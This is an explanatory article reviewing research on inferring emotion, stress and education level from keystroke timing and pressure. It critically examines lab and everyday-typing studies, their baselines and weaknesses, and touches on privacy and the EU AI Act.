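# Inferring emotion and education level from typing: the evidence, the privacy risks and the law

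## What typing data contains and how a model draws conclusions from it

Keystroke dynamics is the measurement of how a person types, rather than what they type. It covers the timing, rhythm and sometimes the pressure of the keystrokes. Like gait and voice, it is a behavioural biometric, a measurement of how a person moves or acts. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly to check who is at the keyboard. Interest in the typist's emotions came later. *The Influence of Emotion on Keyboard Typing* (Lee, Tsui and Hsiao, 2015) dates the run of computer-science studies on that subject from 2009. In *R2BN* (2018), Tsimperidis, Yoo and colleagues presented what was to their knowledge the first model to predict education level from keystroke dynamics alone. The European Union's AI Act now restricts some of these inferences, and it treats emotion and education level differently.

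### Key events and the timings between them

A keyboard signals the computer when a key goes down and again when it comes up. Software that records the time and key name for each signal has almost all the data that keystroke research uses. Web pages can receive the same two events, called keydown and keyup, and Web Platform DX's *Keyboard events* lists support for them in Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari.

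Dwell time is how long the typist holds a key down. Flight time is the interval between releasing one key and pressing the next. Suppose someone types "the" and the software records these times, in milliseconds:

| Key | Pressed at | Released at | Dwell time | Flight time to next key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 95 | 95 | 45 |
| h | 140 | 230 | 90 | 80 |
| e | 310 | 395 | 85 | – |

The same six time stamps also give the time from one key press to the next, which was 140 ms from t to h and 170 ms from h to e. *Keystroke Dynamics*, a survey by Shadman, Wahab and colleagues (2023), lists six timings for any two consecutive keys. Two are dwell times, and the other four are intervals from a press or release of the first key to a press or release of the second. Names for the intervals vary. "Latency" means release to press in the work of Lee and colleagues and press to press in some other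 papers, so figures with the same label may not be comparable across studies.

Flight time is negative when a typist presses the next key before releasing the last one, a habit known as rollover. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) found rollover in 25% of keystrokes on average, and in 40–70% for most fast typists. Tsimperidis and colleagues print a log excerpt in which a volunteer pressed K, pressed A 94 ms later, and released K 5 ms after that, giving a flight time of −5 ms. They used press-to-press intervals in their model to avoid negative values.

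Dhakal and colleagues asked volunteers to copy English sentences in a web browser and kept data from 168,960 of them. The average dwell time was 116 ms and the average press-to-press interval was 239 ms, so the typist of "the" above is quicker than most. Dwell time differed little between people, averaging 129 ms for the slowest tenth of typists and 104 ms for the fastest tenth. Their press-to-press intervals differed far more, averaging 481 ms and 122 ms. Dhakal and colleagues expected their time stamps to be precise to within 10–15 ms on a regular computer, mainly because a standard USB keyboard reports to the computer only about every 10 ms. A difference of two or three milliseconds can therefore be detected only by averaging over many keystrokes.

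Researchers also count errors, pauses and overall speed. Corrections are easy to count because they leave backspace and delete presses in the log (6.3% of all presses in the data of Dhakal and colleagues). Uncorrected errors are harder to count because someone has to know what the typist meant to write. Which pauses count depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses. Dhakal and colleagues dropped intervals of more than five seconds. Smeaton, Krishnamurthy and Suryanarayana, who logged four people's everyday typing for months, dropped everything above one second (*Keystroke Dynamics as Part of Lifelogging*, 2020). A two-second hesitation in mid-sentence would be kept in the first dataset and dropped from the second, although a study of mood or writing skill may need such hesitations.

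### Pressure and touch area

An ordinary keyboard registers whether a key is down, but not how hard it was struck. Tsimperidis and colleagues left pressure out of their model because measuring it would have required a special keyboard, and the appeal of keystroke dynamics is that it needs no extra equipment. Engineers have built keyboards that record force, and *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) uses sensors in a glove instead. Dwell time measures timing, not force, though some writers interpret a long dwell time as a sign of a hard press, and Lee and colleagues also consider that interpretation.

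Touchscreens can also provide data on pressure and contact area, but what is available varies by device. According to Apple's documentation, the *force* property is available only on devices that support 3D Touch, a pressure-sensing display, or the Apple Pencil. Apple's *majorRadius* property gives the approximate size of the contact area. On Android phones, an app can read a pressure value that generally runs from 0 to 1, but according to Android Developers it can go higher depending on the device's calibration, so readings from different phone models may not be comparable. In browsers, if the hardware has no pressure sensor, the reading during a press is a constant 0.5, according to MDN's *PointerEvent* page. A file with a column headed "pressure" may therefore contain no pressure data at all.

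### From timings to a prediction

A classifier is a program that trains on samples whose categories are known, then assigns a category to a new sample. According to Killourhy (2012), in *A Scientific Understanding of Keystroke Dynamics*, it normally also outputs a score for how certain the assignment is. The input must be a fixed-length list of numbers. For the word "the", it could be the dwell and flight times in order: (95, 90, 85, 45, 80).

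This works for fixed text, where every participant types the same passage. With free text, where people type whatever they like, no two samples contain the same keys in the same order, so researchers use averages instead. Each log that Tsimperidis and colleagues used held 2,800 to 4,500 keystrokes. A keyboard of 100 keys allows about 10,000 different dwell times and key-pair intervals, most of them rare, so the researchers kept only 42 keys and 120 pairs. They averaged a key's dwell time if the key occurred at least ten times and a pair's interval if the pair occurred at least five times, and marked the rest as unknown. This reduced each log to a list of 162 values.

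Other researchers summarise typing data differently. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (2026) uses medians, which one long interruption barely changes. *ExPerT* (2026), a system that adapts a chatbot's answers to the user's expertise, can summarise each word separately, using the mean and spread of each type of timing, the typing speed and the number of backspaces.

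The model that Tsimperidis and colleagues adapted, a radial basis function network, shows how such a list becomes a verdict. Training first groups similar samples and stores the centre of each group. For a new sample *x*, the unit that holds centre *c* then produces a response that in the usual form is

exp(−*β* ‖*x* − *c*‖²),

where ‖*x* − *c*‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers and *β* sets how quickly the response fades with distance. Each category's score is a weighted sum of these responses, and the highest score wins.

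In an invented example, one centre is (97, 92, 88, 50, 85), from people who said they were relaxed, and the other is (115, 110, 105, 90, 120), from people who said they were tired. The sample for "the" lies about 8 ms from the "relaxed" centre and 69 ms from the "tired" one, so with equal weights the output is "relaxed". The arithmetic doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so relabelling the groups "school-leaver" and "graduate" would give an equally confident answer about education. The output's meaning comes entirely from the labels in the training data, and its usefulness depends on whether typing really varies with what those labels describe.

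### Why emotion or education might alter typing

Psychologists often describe emotion on two scales, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Anger, sadness and boredom all have low valence, but anger has high arousal and the other two have low arousal. A model that sorts feelings only into positive and negative therefore puts anger and boredom in the same category, though they might well have opposite effects on typing.

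One hypothesis is that emotion affects typing through motor control, since emotion prepares the body for action and typing is a series of small, fast movements. But evidence from other movements is mixed on whether unpleasant emotions speed up or slow down movement. *Influence of emotion on precision grip force control* cites experiments that link the defensive reaction to unpleasant stimuli with faster movement and greater force. In *Intermuscular coherence reveals that affective emotional pictures modulate neural control mechanisms*, people who pointed with an outstretched arm moved more slowly after unpleasant pictures than after pleasant ones.

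A second hypothesis is that an upsetting thought may draw the typist's attention away from the task, causing pauses and mistakes. This effect may depend on arousal. *Arousal modulates the motor interference effect stimulated by pictures of threatening animals* describes an experiment in which people searched for numbers laid over emotional pictures. Negative pictures made them worse at the task when arousal was moderate, but hardly at all when it was high. None of these experiments involved a keyboard, so both ideas remain hypotheses for typing. Fatigue and a change of keyboard also alter typing rhythm, and a model has no independent way to distinguish their effects from those of a change of mood.

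Education most plausibly affects typing through practice, since people who spend longer in education may spend more years writing at a keyboard. Pinet, Zielinski and colleagues (2022), in *Typing expertise in a large student population*, tested 1,301 French university students, of whom only 17 had had any formal typing training, and concluded that frequent use can by itself produce high expertise. But practice is only loosely related to schooling, because a dispatcher without a degree may type all day and a professor may dictate. The study also doesn't compare students with people who left education earlier, since everyone in the sample was at university. Familiarity with a particular keyboard may also play a part, which would make results depend on whether volunteers used their own machine.

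Vocabulary is the other way education might affect typing. Pinet and colleagues describe skilled typing as two linked processes, one that retrieves the word from memory and one that types it more or less automatically. A wide vocabulary should help with retrieval. In *When does word frequency influence written production?*, people who typed the names of pictures started common names 85 ms sooner than rare ones, but the average interval between keystrokes was practically the same (206 and 203 ms). If vocabulary affects typing, the effect should therefore be mainly in the pauses before words, and dwell and flight times within words would show little of it. Like the link with emotion, the link between education and typing is a hypothesis to test.

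### Identity, passing states and lasting traits

The same keystroke log can serve three purposes. Security software compares it with stored profiles to identify the typist. Other models use it to infer the typist's emotional state, which may change within minutes, or their education level, which stays the same for years.

Software that identifies people by their typing relies on differences between typists and has to ignore how each person's typing varies from day to day. Killourhy had three typists enter the same password 50 times each. When plotted on one pair of timings, their entries formed three separate clusters; on another pair, two of the clusters overlapped. Inferring a person's state instead depends on how their typing departs from their own norm, and stable differences between people get in the way. Lee and colleagues found those differences much larger than any effect of emotion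 and suggested building a separate model for each user. Some people's norms are also more stable than others'. In the logs of Smeaton and colleagues, the ranking of fast and slow letter pairs held fairly steady from day to day for the person who typed the most, but shifted a good deal for the other three.

A trait such as education level gives only one label per person, however many hours of typing the researcher collects. A study of education therefore needs many people, because a thousand logs from twenty volunteers are still only twenty cases.

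### How researchers score a model

Training and testing a model requires examples labeled with the correct answer. For emotion, the label is usually a self-report, meaning the emotion participants say they feel. Lee and colleagues, for instance, had people rate valence and arousal on nine-point scales with the help of cartoon figures. A model trained on such labels predicts what people report, which may differ from what they feel.

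In an unseen-person test, researchers test the model only on people whose typing was not used in training. Otherwise, a model can score well by identifying a typist from the training data and returning that person's label. A system meant for strangers has to pass this test, whereas a personal model needs labelled typing from its user before it can make predictions.

The majority baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common category. In the education data collected by Tsimperidis and colleagues, 85 of the 242 logs came from volunteers at bachelor's level, so a program that always answered "bachelor's" would be right 35.1% of the time. Random guessing among the five categories would be right 20% of the time, so a model with 34% accuracy would beat random guessing but still fall below the majority baseline.

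AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It summarises performance across every possible cut-off between "yes" and "no". Anyone who deploys the model must choose one cut-off, and AUC alone is not enough to work out how many people the model would then mislabel.

A classifier that scores well in one test can also do badly in another. Killourhy reports that a neural network for checking identity wrongly rejected legitimate users 1% of the time in its first evaluation, but 86% of the time when he and a colleague rebuilt and retested it. He argues that a classifier's error rate depends on the typists, the text, the timings chosen and other test conditions.

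### Typing rhythm and the meaning of the text

A raw keystroke log contains the text as well as the typing rhythm. In the excerpt where K and A overlap, the next keys are I and the space bar, so the volunteer typed *kai*, Greek for "and". Anyone who has such a file can read what the volunteer wrote, including passwords unless the software skips them.

Software can separate typing measurements from the text itself. *WildKey* (Rodrigues, Montague and colleagues, 2021) describes an Android research keyboard that processes everyday typing on the phone, ignores password fields, and sends on only figures such as dwell time, flight time, touch size and error rates. The keyboard can measure dwell and flight times without knowing the words, but to calculate error rates it has to compare what the person typed with a spell checker's guess at what they meant, so it handles the text briefly before discarding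 it.

Separating typing rhythm from the words typed matters for evidence because a message such as "I am furious" reveals its writer's mood whatever the rhythm. Some stress studies feed a model both timings and features of the language, so their accuracy is not evidence for rhythm alone. Lee and colleagues removed the influence of words by having everyone type the digits 748596132. The separation also matters in law because the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, and the meaning of a sentence is not a measurement of the body or of behaviour.

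## Laboratory experiments on emotion and typing

To test whether emotion changes typing, researchers can induce an emotion with a sound, a video, a memory or a stressful task, then record how people type. If the same people type the same text with and without the emotion, in random order, a consistent difference is good evidence that the emotion caused it. Few experiments meet all these conditions. The better-controlled ones have mostly found changes in timing that are small or that differ from person to person. Results for how hard people press the keys are more promising, but they come from small samples and conflict in places. Several of the high accuracy figures for inferring emotion come from studies in which people typed different words in different emotional states.

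### The size of the effect on timing

Lee and colleagues set out to measure the effect of emotion on typing directly, without a classifier. They played 52 students at a university in Taiwan 63 six-second sounds from a standard collection that psychologists compiled to provoke a wide range of feelings. After each sound, the student typed the same nine digits once on the number pad, then rated their feelings. The researchers sorted the ratings into three levels of valence and three of arousal, and compared dwell time, flight time and accuracy across the nine combinations.

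Valence had no detectable effect on dwell time, flight time or accuracy. Arousal affected both timings but not accuracy. Dwell time averaged 108.8 ms when students reported low arousal and 106.7 ms when they reported high arousal. Flight time was longest at medium arousal (108.0 ms), compared with 103.3 ms at low arousal and 104.3 ms at high arousal.

These effects are much smaller than the differences between students. Students' average dwell times had a standard deviation of about 24 ms, roughly twelve times the gap between high and low arousal. In an analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in a measurement among its possible sources, differences between students account for about 95% of the variation in dwell time and arousal for less than 0.2%. Lee and colleagues also report 9% for arousal, but they calculated that figure after removing the differences between students.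 Software can remove those differences only if it already has data on how the person normally types.

Even a little practice affected typing more than emotion did. During a 40-second warm-up, average flight time fell from 216 ms on the first attempt to 125 ms on the last, and dwell time fell by 8 ms.

The flight-time result also depends on which students are included. Lee and colleagues excluded 11 students because their ratings hardly varied, which left too many cells in the grid empty. When the researchers put these students back and filled the gaps with averages, the effect on dwell time remained, but the effect on flight time was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.38, far above the usual threshold of 0.05). The 11 students had shown the opposite pattern to the rest.

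The researchers chose the sounds but grouped the trials by the students' own ratings, which weakens the evidence that arousal changed the typing. Anything that built up over the session, such as boredom with the task, could have both lowered the arousal ratings and altered the typing. Lee and colleagues interpret the longer dwell times at low arousal as a sign of tiredness, sadness or boredom, but they report that the sounds had made people feel annoyed or alarmed rather than any of these.

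### Stress and timing

A larger experiment at Carnegie Mellon University used a much longer induction. In *Exploring keystroke dynamics for insider threat detection*, Lau (2019) reasons that an employee doing something illicit is probably under stress, which typing might reveal. The 116 participants watched relaxing film scenes for half an hour and then typed "great friends are good to have" 80 times. Next they spent 15 minutes monitoring several tasks at once while receiving negative feedback, and typed the phrase another 80 times. Lau's team recorded heart activity, blood pressure and breathing, and gave participants questionnaires, so that if they found no stress in the typing, they could check whether participants had been stressed at all.

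Lau first built a separate model for each person, training it on half of that person's relaxed and stressed repetitions and testing it on the other half. These models were right 89.5% of the time on average. Every participant had at least nine timings whose average shifted by more than 10% between the two rounds. When Lau trained models on all but one participant and tested them on the person left out, average accuracy was only 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

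The two results are consistent because people reacted to stress differently. The same timing could grow longer in one person and shorter in another, and no timing changed in the same direction for everyone. Lau also looked for groups of people who reacted alike and found none. Lau used off-the-shelf algorithms and estimated that refining them might improve results by 5–15%. A stronger model available in 2026 might well beat 59%, but it would still have to work out from the typing alone which way a stranger's rhythm shifts under stress.

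The 89.5% probably reflects some changes unrelated to stress. Relaxed typing always came before stressed typing, so practice, tiredness or a different sitting position could have helped the models distinguish the two rounds. A comparison group that typed two rounds without stress would show how much these other factors matter. Wetherell, Lau and Maxion later published the experiment in a psychology journal as *The Effect of Socially Evaluated Multitasking Stress on Typing Rhythms*.

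Freihaut and Göritz found almost no evidence that stress affects typing in two experiments reported in *Does Peoples’ Keyboard Typing Reflect Their Stress Level?* (2021). In the laboratory, 53 people typed under both high and low stress, in random order. The high-stress condition was a mental arithmetic test with a seven-second limit for each problem, a ticking clock and the threat of further testing for anyone who did badly. Online, the researchers randomly assigned 924 people to a hard or an easy counting task and told those with the hard task that it was an intelligence test. Participants then typed a few six-character strings, much like passwords.

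Only one of the 11 typing features in the laboratory study differed significantly between high and low stress. Average typing latency was 589 ms under high stress and 570 ms under low stress, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations that was barely significant (p = 0.0495). The online study did not reproduce this result. In that study, the variability of dwell time changed more in the low-stress group than in the high-stress group, but the two groups did not differ significantly after the stress task. Classifiers trained to tell high stress from low did no better than chance, even when they used the change in each person's typing instead of the raw timings.

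These null results don't contradict Lau's outright. Participants in the laboratory typed only 42 digits per condition, compared with about 2,400 characters in each of Lau's rounds, and they typed with the right hand alone because the left carried electrodes. Online, the high-stress group rated itself only 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations more stressed than the other group. But many real uses would resemble this study more than Lau's. A login page, for example, gets one short string from a person whose mood has shifted a little. On this evidence, such a string is not enough to detect stress.

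### Typing pressure

*Under Pressure* (Hernandez, Paredes and colleagues, 2014) measured typing force directly, using an experimental keyboard that gave readings from 0 to 254. The 24 participants, recruited through mailing lists at a large technology company, did two typing tasks under relaxed and stressful conditions, in an order that varied between people. In one task, they wrote for about five minutes about a relaxing memory and a stressful one. In the other, they copied a short biography of Napoleon for three minutes. In the stressful version of the copying task, they had to type as fast as they could against a timer, with traffic noise in their headphones and a mixture of fonts on the screen. The person who typed the most could triple their pay.

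Most people pressed harder under stress. The increase was statistically significant for 21 of the 24 participants in the copying task and for 19 in the memory task. One participant typed significantly more softly while writing about a stressful memory of past episodes of depression. Typing speed did not change significantly in either task, although the researchers had told people to hurry in one of them. They did not analyse dwell or flight times, so the experiment doesn't show whether the stress could have been detected in some other way with an ordinary keyboard.

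The 79% is the share of people whose typing pressure rose, not the accuracy of a stress detector. Hernandez and colleagues compared each person's stressed keystrokes with the same person's relaxed ones. With several minutes of typing in each condition, even a slight average increase can be statistically significant. About 60 to 90 seconds of typing was enough to show the increase in 17 of the 24 people. But the size of the change varied greatly between people, and Hernandez and colleagues recommended a separate model for each user.

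Things other than stress could also make someone press harder. In the copying task, people were racing for a reward, and Hernandez and colleagues note that excitement or physical activity also increases muscle activity. The memory task is better evidence about stress because it involved no race, though the two texts were different. People's impressions of their own typing don't help much either. Hernandez and colleagues cite one survey in which 65 of 100 respondents said they typed harder when angry and another in which only 118 of 769 students said they hit the keys harder under stress.

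Two touchscreen studies found opposite links between negative emotion and typing pressure. Exposito, Hernandez and Picard (2018), in *Affective Keys*, had 11 people write on a smartphone about a stressful experience and a relaxing one. The more stress they reported, the more their typing pressure rose. Trojahn, Arndt and colleagues, in *Emotion Recognition through Keystroke Dynamics on Touchscreen Keyboards* (2013), expected the same pattern but found that people who felt worse pressed more lightly, typed more slowly and made more corrections.

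Trojahn and colleagues had a much larger sample, but their evidence is weaker than it looks because the link they found between valence and typing is only a correlation. They asked 152 people to copy a neutral text on one of two identical phones, and randomly assigned them to have no time limit, five minutes or three and a half minutes. The average arousal rating rose from 3.63 with no limit to 4.41 with five minutes and 4.66 with three and a half. Valence, however, was almost the same with no limit (4.48) as with the tightest one (4.50), so the time limits can't explain why some people felt worse than others. Slow typists may have felt bad because they were falling behind.

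The link is also very weak. Speed, corrections and pressure together explained about 2% of the variation in valence. Adding the participants' education level to the model raised the figure to 7%, so education predicted how pleasant people felt better than typing did. Each participant rated their feelings for the whole task, but the analysis treats 6,221 typed words as separate cases. This makes chance patterns look far more certain than they are, which is a good reason to give little weight to the reversed result for pressure.

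In *Towards Participant-Independent Stress Detection Using Instrumented Peripherals*, Silva, Wang and Gutierrez-Osuna tested whether typing pressure could help a model recognise stress in people whose data it had not been trained on. They fixed force sensors to the underside of an ordinary keyboard and invited 25 people to the laboratory on four different days. At each session, participants wrote descriptions of paintings under an easy and a hard condition. The hard condition began with a difficult version of the Stroop test, in which the word "blue" might appear in orange letters and participants had to pick either the word or the colour. Then, while they wrote, arithmetic problems interrupted them about every 30 seconds, and a loud buzzer sounded when they got one wrong.

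Silva and colleagues deliberately avoided using time pressure on the typing itself. A deadline makes people type faster whether or not it upsets them, so a model that seems to detect stress may only be detecting hurry. They also discarded everything people typed during an arithmetic problem and the five keystrokes after it, since typing took about that long to return to its usual speed. In an unseen-person test, where guessing would score 50%, their model achieved these accuracies:

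| Measurements | All features | Best combination of features |
|---|---|---|
| Timing only | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| Pressure only | 67.1% | 71.3% |
| Timing and pressure | 72.4% | 74.5% |

The researchers found the best combinations by trying all 1,023 and keeping those that scored highest. In such a search, a combination can score highest partly by chance, so the middle column is the safer guide. On either measure, adding pressure to timing raises the score by about seven percentage points.

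This is the best result for strangers among the stress experiments, and well above Lau's 59%, but it may partly reflect how much participants wrote. The researchers entered zero for any pair of keys a participant never typed during a block, and people who are repeatedly interrupted by arithmetic may write less and so leave more zeros. The model may also have detected distraction as much as distress, because interruptions divide a person's attention and participants reported only a small change in feeling while writing. On a seven-point scale, arousal was 0.44 points higher in the hard condition and valence 0.26 points lower.

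### When the words change with the emotion

EmoSurv, a dataset that Maalej and Kallel released in 2020, covers anger, happiness, calm, sadness and a neutral state. Participants typed text on a website, watched a video meant to provoke one of the four emotions, and typed again. They also had to answer questions about the video to prove that they had paid attention. The documentation lists 124 participants. In *Identifying Users’ Emotional States through Keystroke Dynamics* (2022), Marrone and Sansone found only 83 different user numbers in the files. Several people seemed to share some of those numbers, and after separating these people, Marrone and Sansone counted 116 participants.

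EmoSurv's fixed-text task uses a different sentence for each emotion, with wording to match and a different length. A model can therefore get the emotion right by recognising the sentence. The neutral sentence is by far the longest and took people 110 seconds on average, compared with 52 to 68 seconds for the others. Participants also typed it before watching any video, when they were new to the task. Even a perfect score on this dataset would therefore not show that emotion had changed anyone's typing.

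Marrone and Sansone wanted a method that would work on short messages. They cut each typing session into 15-second windows, with a new window starting every 7.5 seconds, and described each window by 20 features, such as the number of keys pressed, the spread of dwell and flight times and the number of backspaces. They also added personal details such as age range and gender. They tested the classifier on people who were not in its training data.

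Their best model reached 76% accuracy. Always guessing "neutral" would have given a baseline of 48.5%, because 116 of the 239 typed sentences were neutral. But the model used every window from a session, however long the session was. When the researchers tested the same type of classifier on samples of five windows, covering 45 seconds of typing, accuracy fell to between 48% and 52%, close to the baseline. A neural network trained on the shorter samples scored between 41% and 57%.

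Marrone and Sansone's results don't support their conclusion that about 30 seconds of typing is enough to recognise an emotion as accurately as methods that use whole sessions, because the 76% accuracy comes from whole sessions. The drop in accuracy would make sense if the model had relied partly on session length, which is a clue to which sentence was typed, but they did not test that explanation. Accuracy was also uneven, at 93% for neutral typing and 56% for anger. They left the dataset's free text for future work.

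In *Keystroke dynamics patterns while writing positive and negative opinions* (2021), the positive and negative texts differed in wording by design. Fifty computer science students wrote about their best and worst subjects and teachers. One student typed random letters, so the researchers analysed the other 49. They calculated 51 features, including timings for pairs and triples of keys, typing speed and how often students used particular keys. Twelve of these features differed significantly between positive and negative opinions.

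When a researcher tests 51 features, however, two or three will usually pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. After a standard correction for this, only how often the student pressed the space bar still passed. That depends on word length, so it reflects what students wrote more than their typing rhythm. The best classifier scored about 0.62 on a measure where guessing would give roughly 0.5, and it needed each student's overall typing as a baseline. The researchers called the result only slightly better than guessing.

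They also tried to predict how the students said they felt. The best average score was higher, at 0.76, but most students had reported feeling fairly good, and the model did very badly on the minority who had not. It would therefore be of little use to an employer or school that wanted to find unhappy people. A task is also a poor substitute for an emotion. Students reported less pleasure on average after the negative opinions, but someone can describe a terrible teacher without getting upset again.

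The 87% figure for recognising joy comes from Nahin, Alam and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying emotion by keystroke dynamics and text pattern analysis*. Instead of inducing emotions, the researchers had volunteers record how they felt after typing set passages and at intervals during normal computer use, choosing among joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. They then combined keystroke timing with a text analysis that compared the words typed with a database of words and sentences expressing each emotion.

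According to *Does your computer know how you're feeling?* (2014), a press release from the journal's publisher, the combined method was 87% accurate for joy and 81% for anger, and it improved on the separate methods for five of the seven emotions. We can learn almost nothing about typing rhythm alone from these figures. Rhythm would have added two points if the words by themselves had given 85%, but 27 if they had given 60%. It also matters how accuracy was measured. If the 87% is the share of correct answers to "is this joy or not?", and all seven emotions were equally common, a program that always answered "no" would have been right 86% of the time.

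Freihaut and Göritz describe a stress study by Vizer, Zhou and Sears (2009) in which 24 people wrote imaginary emails after mental stress, after physical stress and in a neutral state. A model that used 42 measures of typing and language recognised mental stress with 75% accuracy and physical stress with 62.5%. The participants also copied standard texts, but the researchers published only the results for free writing. Freihaut and Göritz mention this as a possible sign of publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished. If they are right, the published studies overstate how much typing reveals.

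Later datasets also combine text with keystroke data. For *Non acted text and keystrokes database and learning methods*, 69 people watched videos and then wrote about them in their own words.

### From induced stress to real emotion

Of these experiments, the one by Hernandez and colleagues comes closest to showing cause and effect. The same people typed under both conditions, in varying order, and most pressed harder in the stressful one. However, the experiment shows the effect of noise, hurry and reward combined, or of recalling something unpleasant, rather than of stress itself. Silva and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own work: they trained their model on which task a person was doing, not on how stressed that person was.

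The emotions produced in these experiments were also mild. Participants in Hernandez and colleagues' study rated their stress in the stressful conditions only slightly above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and the researchers found no significant differences in the skin conductance measures they compared. No ethics board would let researchers make someone as angry or frightened as a dismissal letter might. Real distress could leave a much clearer trace in typing. It could also make people stop typing, or type with unusual care because they are writing to the person who upset them.

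Lau deliberately chose an artificial task, typing one phrase 80 times. Repetition removes the variation that different words, pauses for thought and interruptions cause in everyday typing, so the effect of stress is easier to detect. Lau presented the experiment as a first step and suggested that later studies let people use their own computers and do more realistic work.

The participants were also unusual. Many were university students in their early twenties, and Hernandez and colleagues drew almost all of theirs from computer science and related fields. Lau excluded anyone with a diagnosed stress, anxiety, sleep, heart or neurological disorder and asked participants to avoid caffeine and alcohol beforehand. These are sensible precautions in an experiment, but any large workplace has employees who are anxious, sleep badly and drink coffee, and this study doesn't show how they type.

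Finally, an experimenter induces stress and measures how typing changes, whereas a monitoring system has to infer stress from a change in typing. The share of its warnings that are correct depends on how common stress is. In the experiment by Silva and colleagues, half the samples came from the stressful condition. If employees were instead stressed in 100 out of 1,000 work periods, a model that classified 74.5% of both stressed and calm periods correctly would flag about 75 of the stressed periods and about 230 of the 900 calm ones, so roughly three out of four warnings would be false.

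## Studies of everyday typing on phones and computers

Researchers study feelings that arise naturally by installing logging software on people's own devices and asking them several times a day how they feel, a method psychologists call experience sampling. The typing comes from real work and conversations, and a study can run for weeks, but researchers can't control what else affects the typing. Someone who reports stress on a Monday morning may also be tired, in a hurry and writing to different people than on Sunday. Typing can therefore help predict mood in such data even if mood did not cause the change in typing.

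Reported performance on people who were not in the training data ranges from barely above chance to an AUC of about 0.8. The newest large study is near the bottom of that range.

### Early work on computers

Epp, Lippold and Mandryk collected computer users' keystrokes and self-reports in everyday life for *Identifying Emotional States Using Keystroke Dynamics* (2011). Participants also retyped a set text, according to *Keystroke dynamics patterns while writing positive and negative opinions*. The researchers built classifiers for 15 emotional states. The best distinguished two levels of a single state, with 77% to 88% accuracy for confidence, hesitance, nervousness, relaxation, sadness and tiredness. Accuracy for anger and excitement was 84%, but the researchers called those two results only promising.

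How good these figures are depends on the majority baseline for each state. The six headline states are also the ones with the best results out of 15, so luck may have raised their scores.

### Four emotions on a phone

*Evaluating Effectiveness of Smartphone Typing as an Indicator of User Emotion* (Ghosh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2017) reports a three-week study of 22 graduate students who used TapSense, an Android keyboard app inspired by the work of Epp and colleagues. The keyboard stored the time of each tap and any character that was not a letter or digit, but not the text. When a student left an app after typing at least 80 characters, and at least half an hour after the last prompt, TapSense displayed a prompt to choose happy, sad, stressed or relaxed. Each option stands for a different combination of high or low valence and high or low arousal.

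The students produced 2,705 usable typing sessions and labelled 52% of them relaxed and 9% sad. Ghosh and colleagues trained a separate model for each student on the time between taps, the shares of backspaces and special characters, and the length of the session. The average AUC was 73%. The often-quoted maximum of 94% came from one student's model, and three students' models scored 60% or less.

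The 73% also depends on how the researchers dealt with rare emotions. They added artificial sessions using a standard technique called SMOTE, which takes two similar records of the same emotion, *x* and *y*, and creates a new one on the line between them:

*x* + *λ*(*y* − *x*), where *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1.

The researchers then tested the models on the enlarged data, which included the artificial sessions. A model can easily classify an artificial session if it has trained on the two real sessions used to create it. Adding only 9% more records raised the average AUC from 65% to 73%. For stress, the F-score rose from 0.15 to 0.50. This score combines the share of "stressed" predictions that are correct with the share of stressed sessions the model finds. The 65% AUC is therefore probably the better guide to performance on real sessions.

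Even that figure may be too high. The researchers used each student's answer to label the typing sessions before it, and they divided sessions between training and testing without regard to time. Two sessions from the same half-hour, with the same label, could therefore be used one for training and the other for testing.

Mandi, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Emotion Detection from Smartphone Keyboard Interactions*, avoided the first of these problems by adding artificial records only to the training data. They recorded 18 people for three weeks, with the same four emotions, and compared two kinds of personal model. One used timing, meaning the average and quartiles of the intervals between taps. The other used rhythm, meaning regular rises and falls in those intervals. For a session with *n* intervals *v*₀, *v*₁, … , *v*ₙ₋₁, they calculated

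*x*ₖ = Σ *v*ⱼ cos(2π*kj*/*n*),

which is large when the intervals rise and fall *k* times during the session, and kept the three largest values. The timing models had an average AUC of 72% and the rhythm models 67%. Combining the two gave 73%, so rhythm added almost nothing.

The rhythm measure may also be cruder than it sounds. When *k* is zero, every cosine equals 1, so *x*₀ is the sum of the intervals, which is the total typing time. No other value can exceed it, so if the researchers included *k* = 0, one of their three rhythm measures was total typing time.

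The timing models were best at recognising happiness (80%) and worst at stress (57%). Scores for individual participants are unreliable because each person's test set held only a fifth of their sessions. One participant's perfect score covers only two emotions, since the test set contained no sad or stressed sessions. The study is also weak confirmation of TapSense, because it comes from largely the same researchers and the two datasets may well overlap. In both papers, participants' ages run from 24 to 33, and the researchers discarded 2.5% of sessions as unanswered and 22% as too short.

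### Personal models and unseen people

Ghosh and colleagues also tried a general model, which would need no self-reports from a new user. They tested it on each student after training it on all the others. The average AUC was 71%, only two points below that of the personal models, but results varied far more between students, with a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 9. The general model worked very well for a few students, but for 42% of the students the AUC was below 60%.

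The best results for strangers come from Wampfler, Klingler and colleagues (2022), in *Affective State Prediction from Smartphone Touch and Sensor Data in the Wild*. For about ten weeks, 82 people, most of them students in Zurich, used a research keyboard and filled in 30,083 self-reports. They rated their valence, arousal and dominance, which is how far they felt in control. The model takes the last 80 keystrokes before a report, arranges the timings in a 38 × 38 grid with one cell for each pair of keys, and processes the grid with a neural network designed for images. The researchers recorded the phone's movements as well. They sorted each rating into low, medium or high and measured accuracy on people left out of training:

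| Rating | Majority baseline | Keystrokes only | Keystrokes and movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 62% | 66% | 70% |
| Arousal | 42% | 63% | 65% |
| Dominance | 40% | 67% | 68% |

Keystrokes alone improved on the baseline by 21 percentage points for arousal but only four for valence. That fits the experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which arousal affected timing slightly and valence had no detectable effect.

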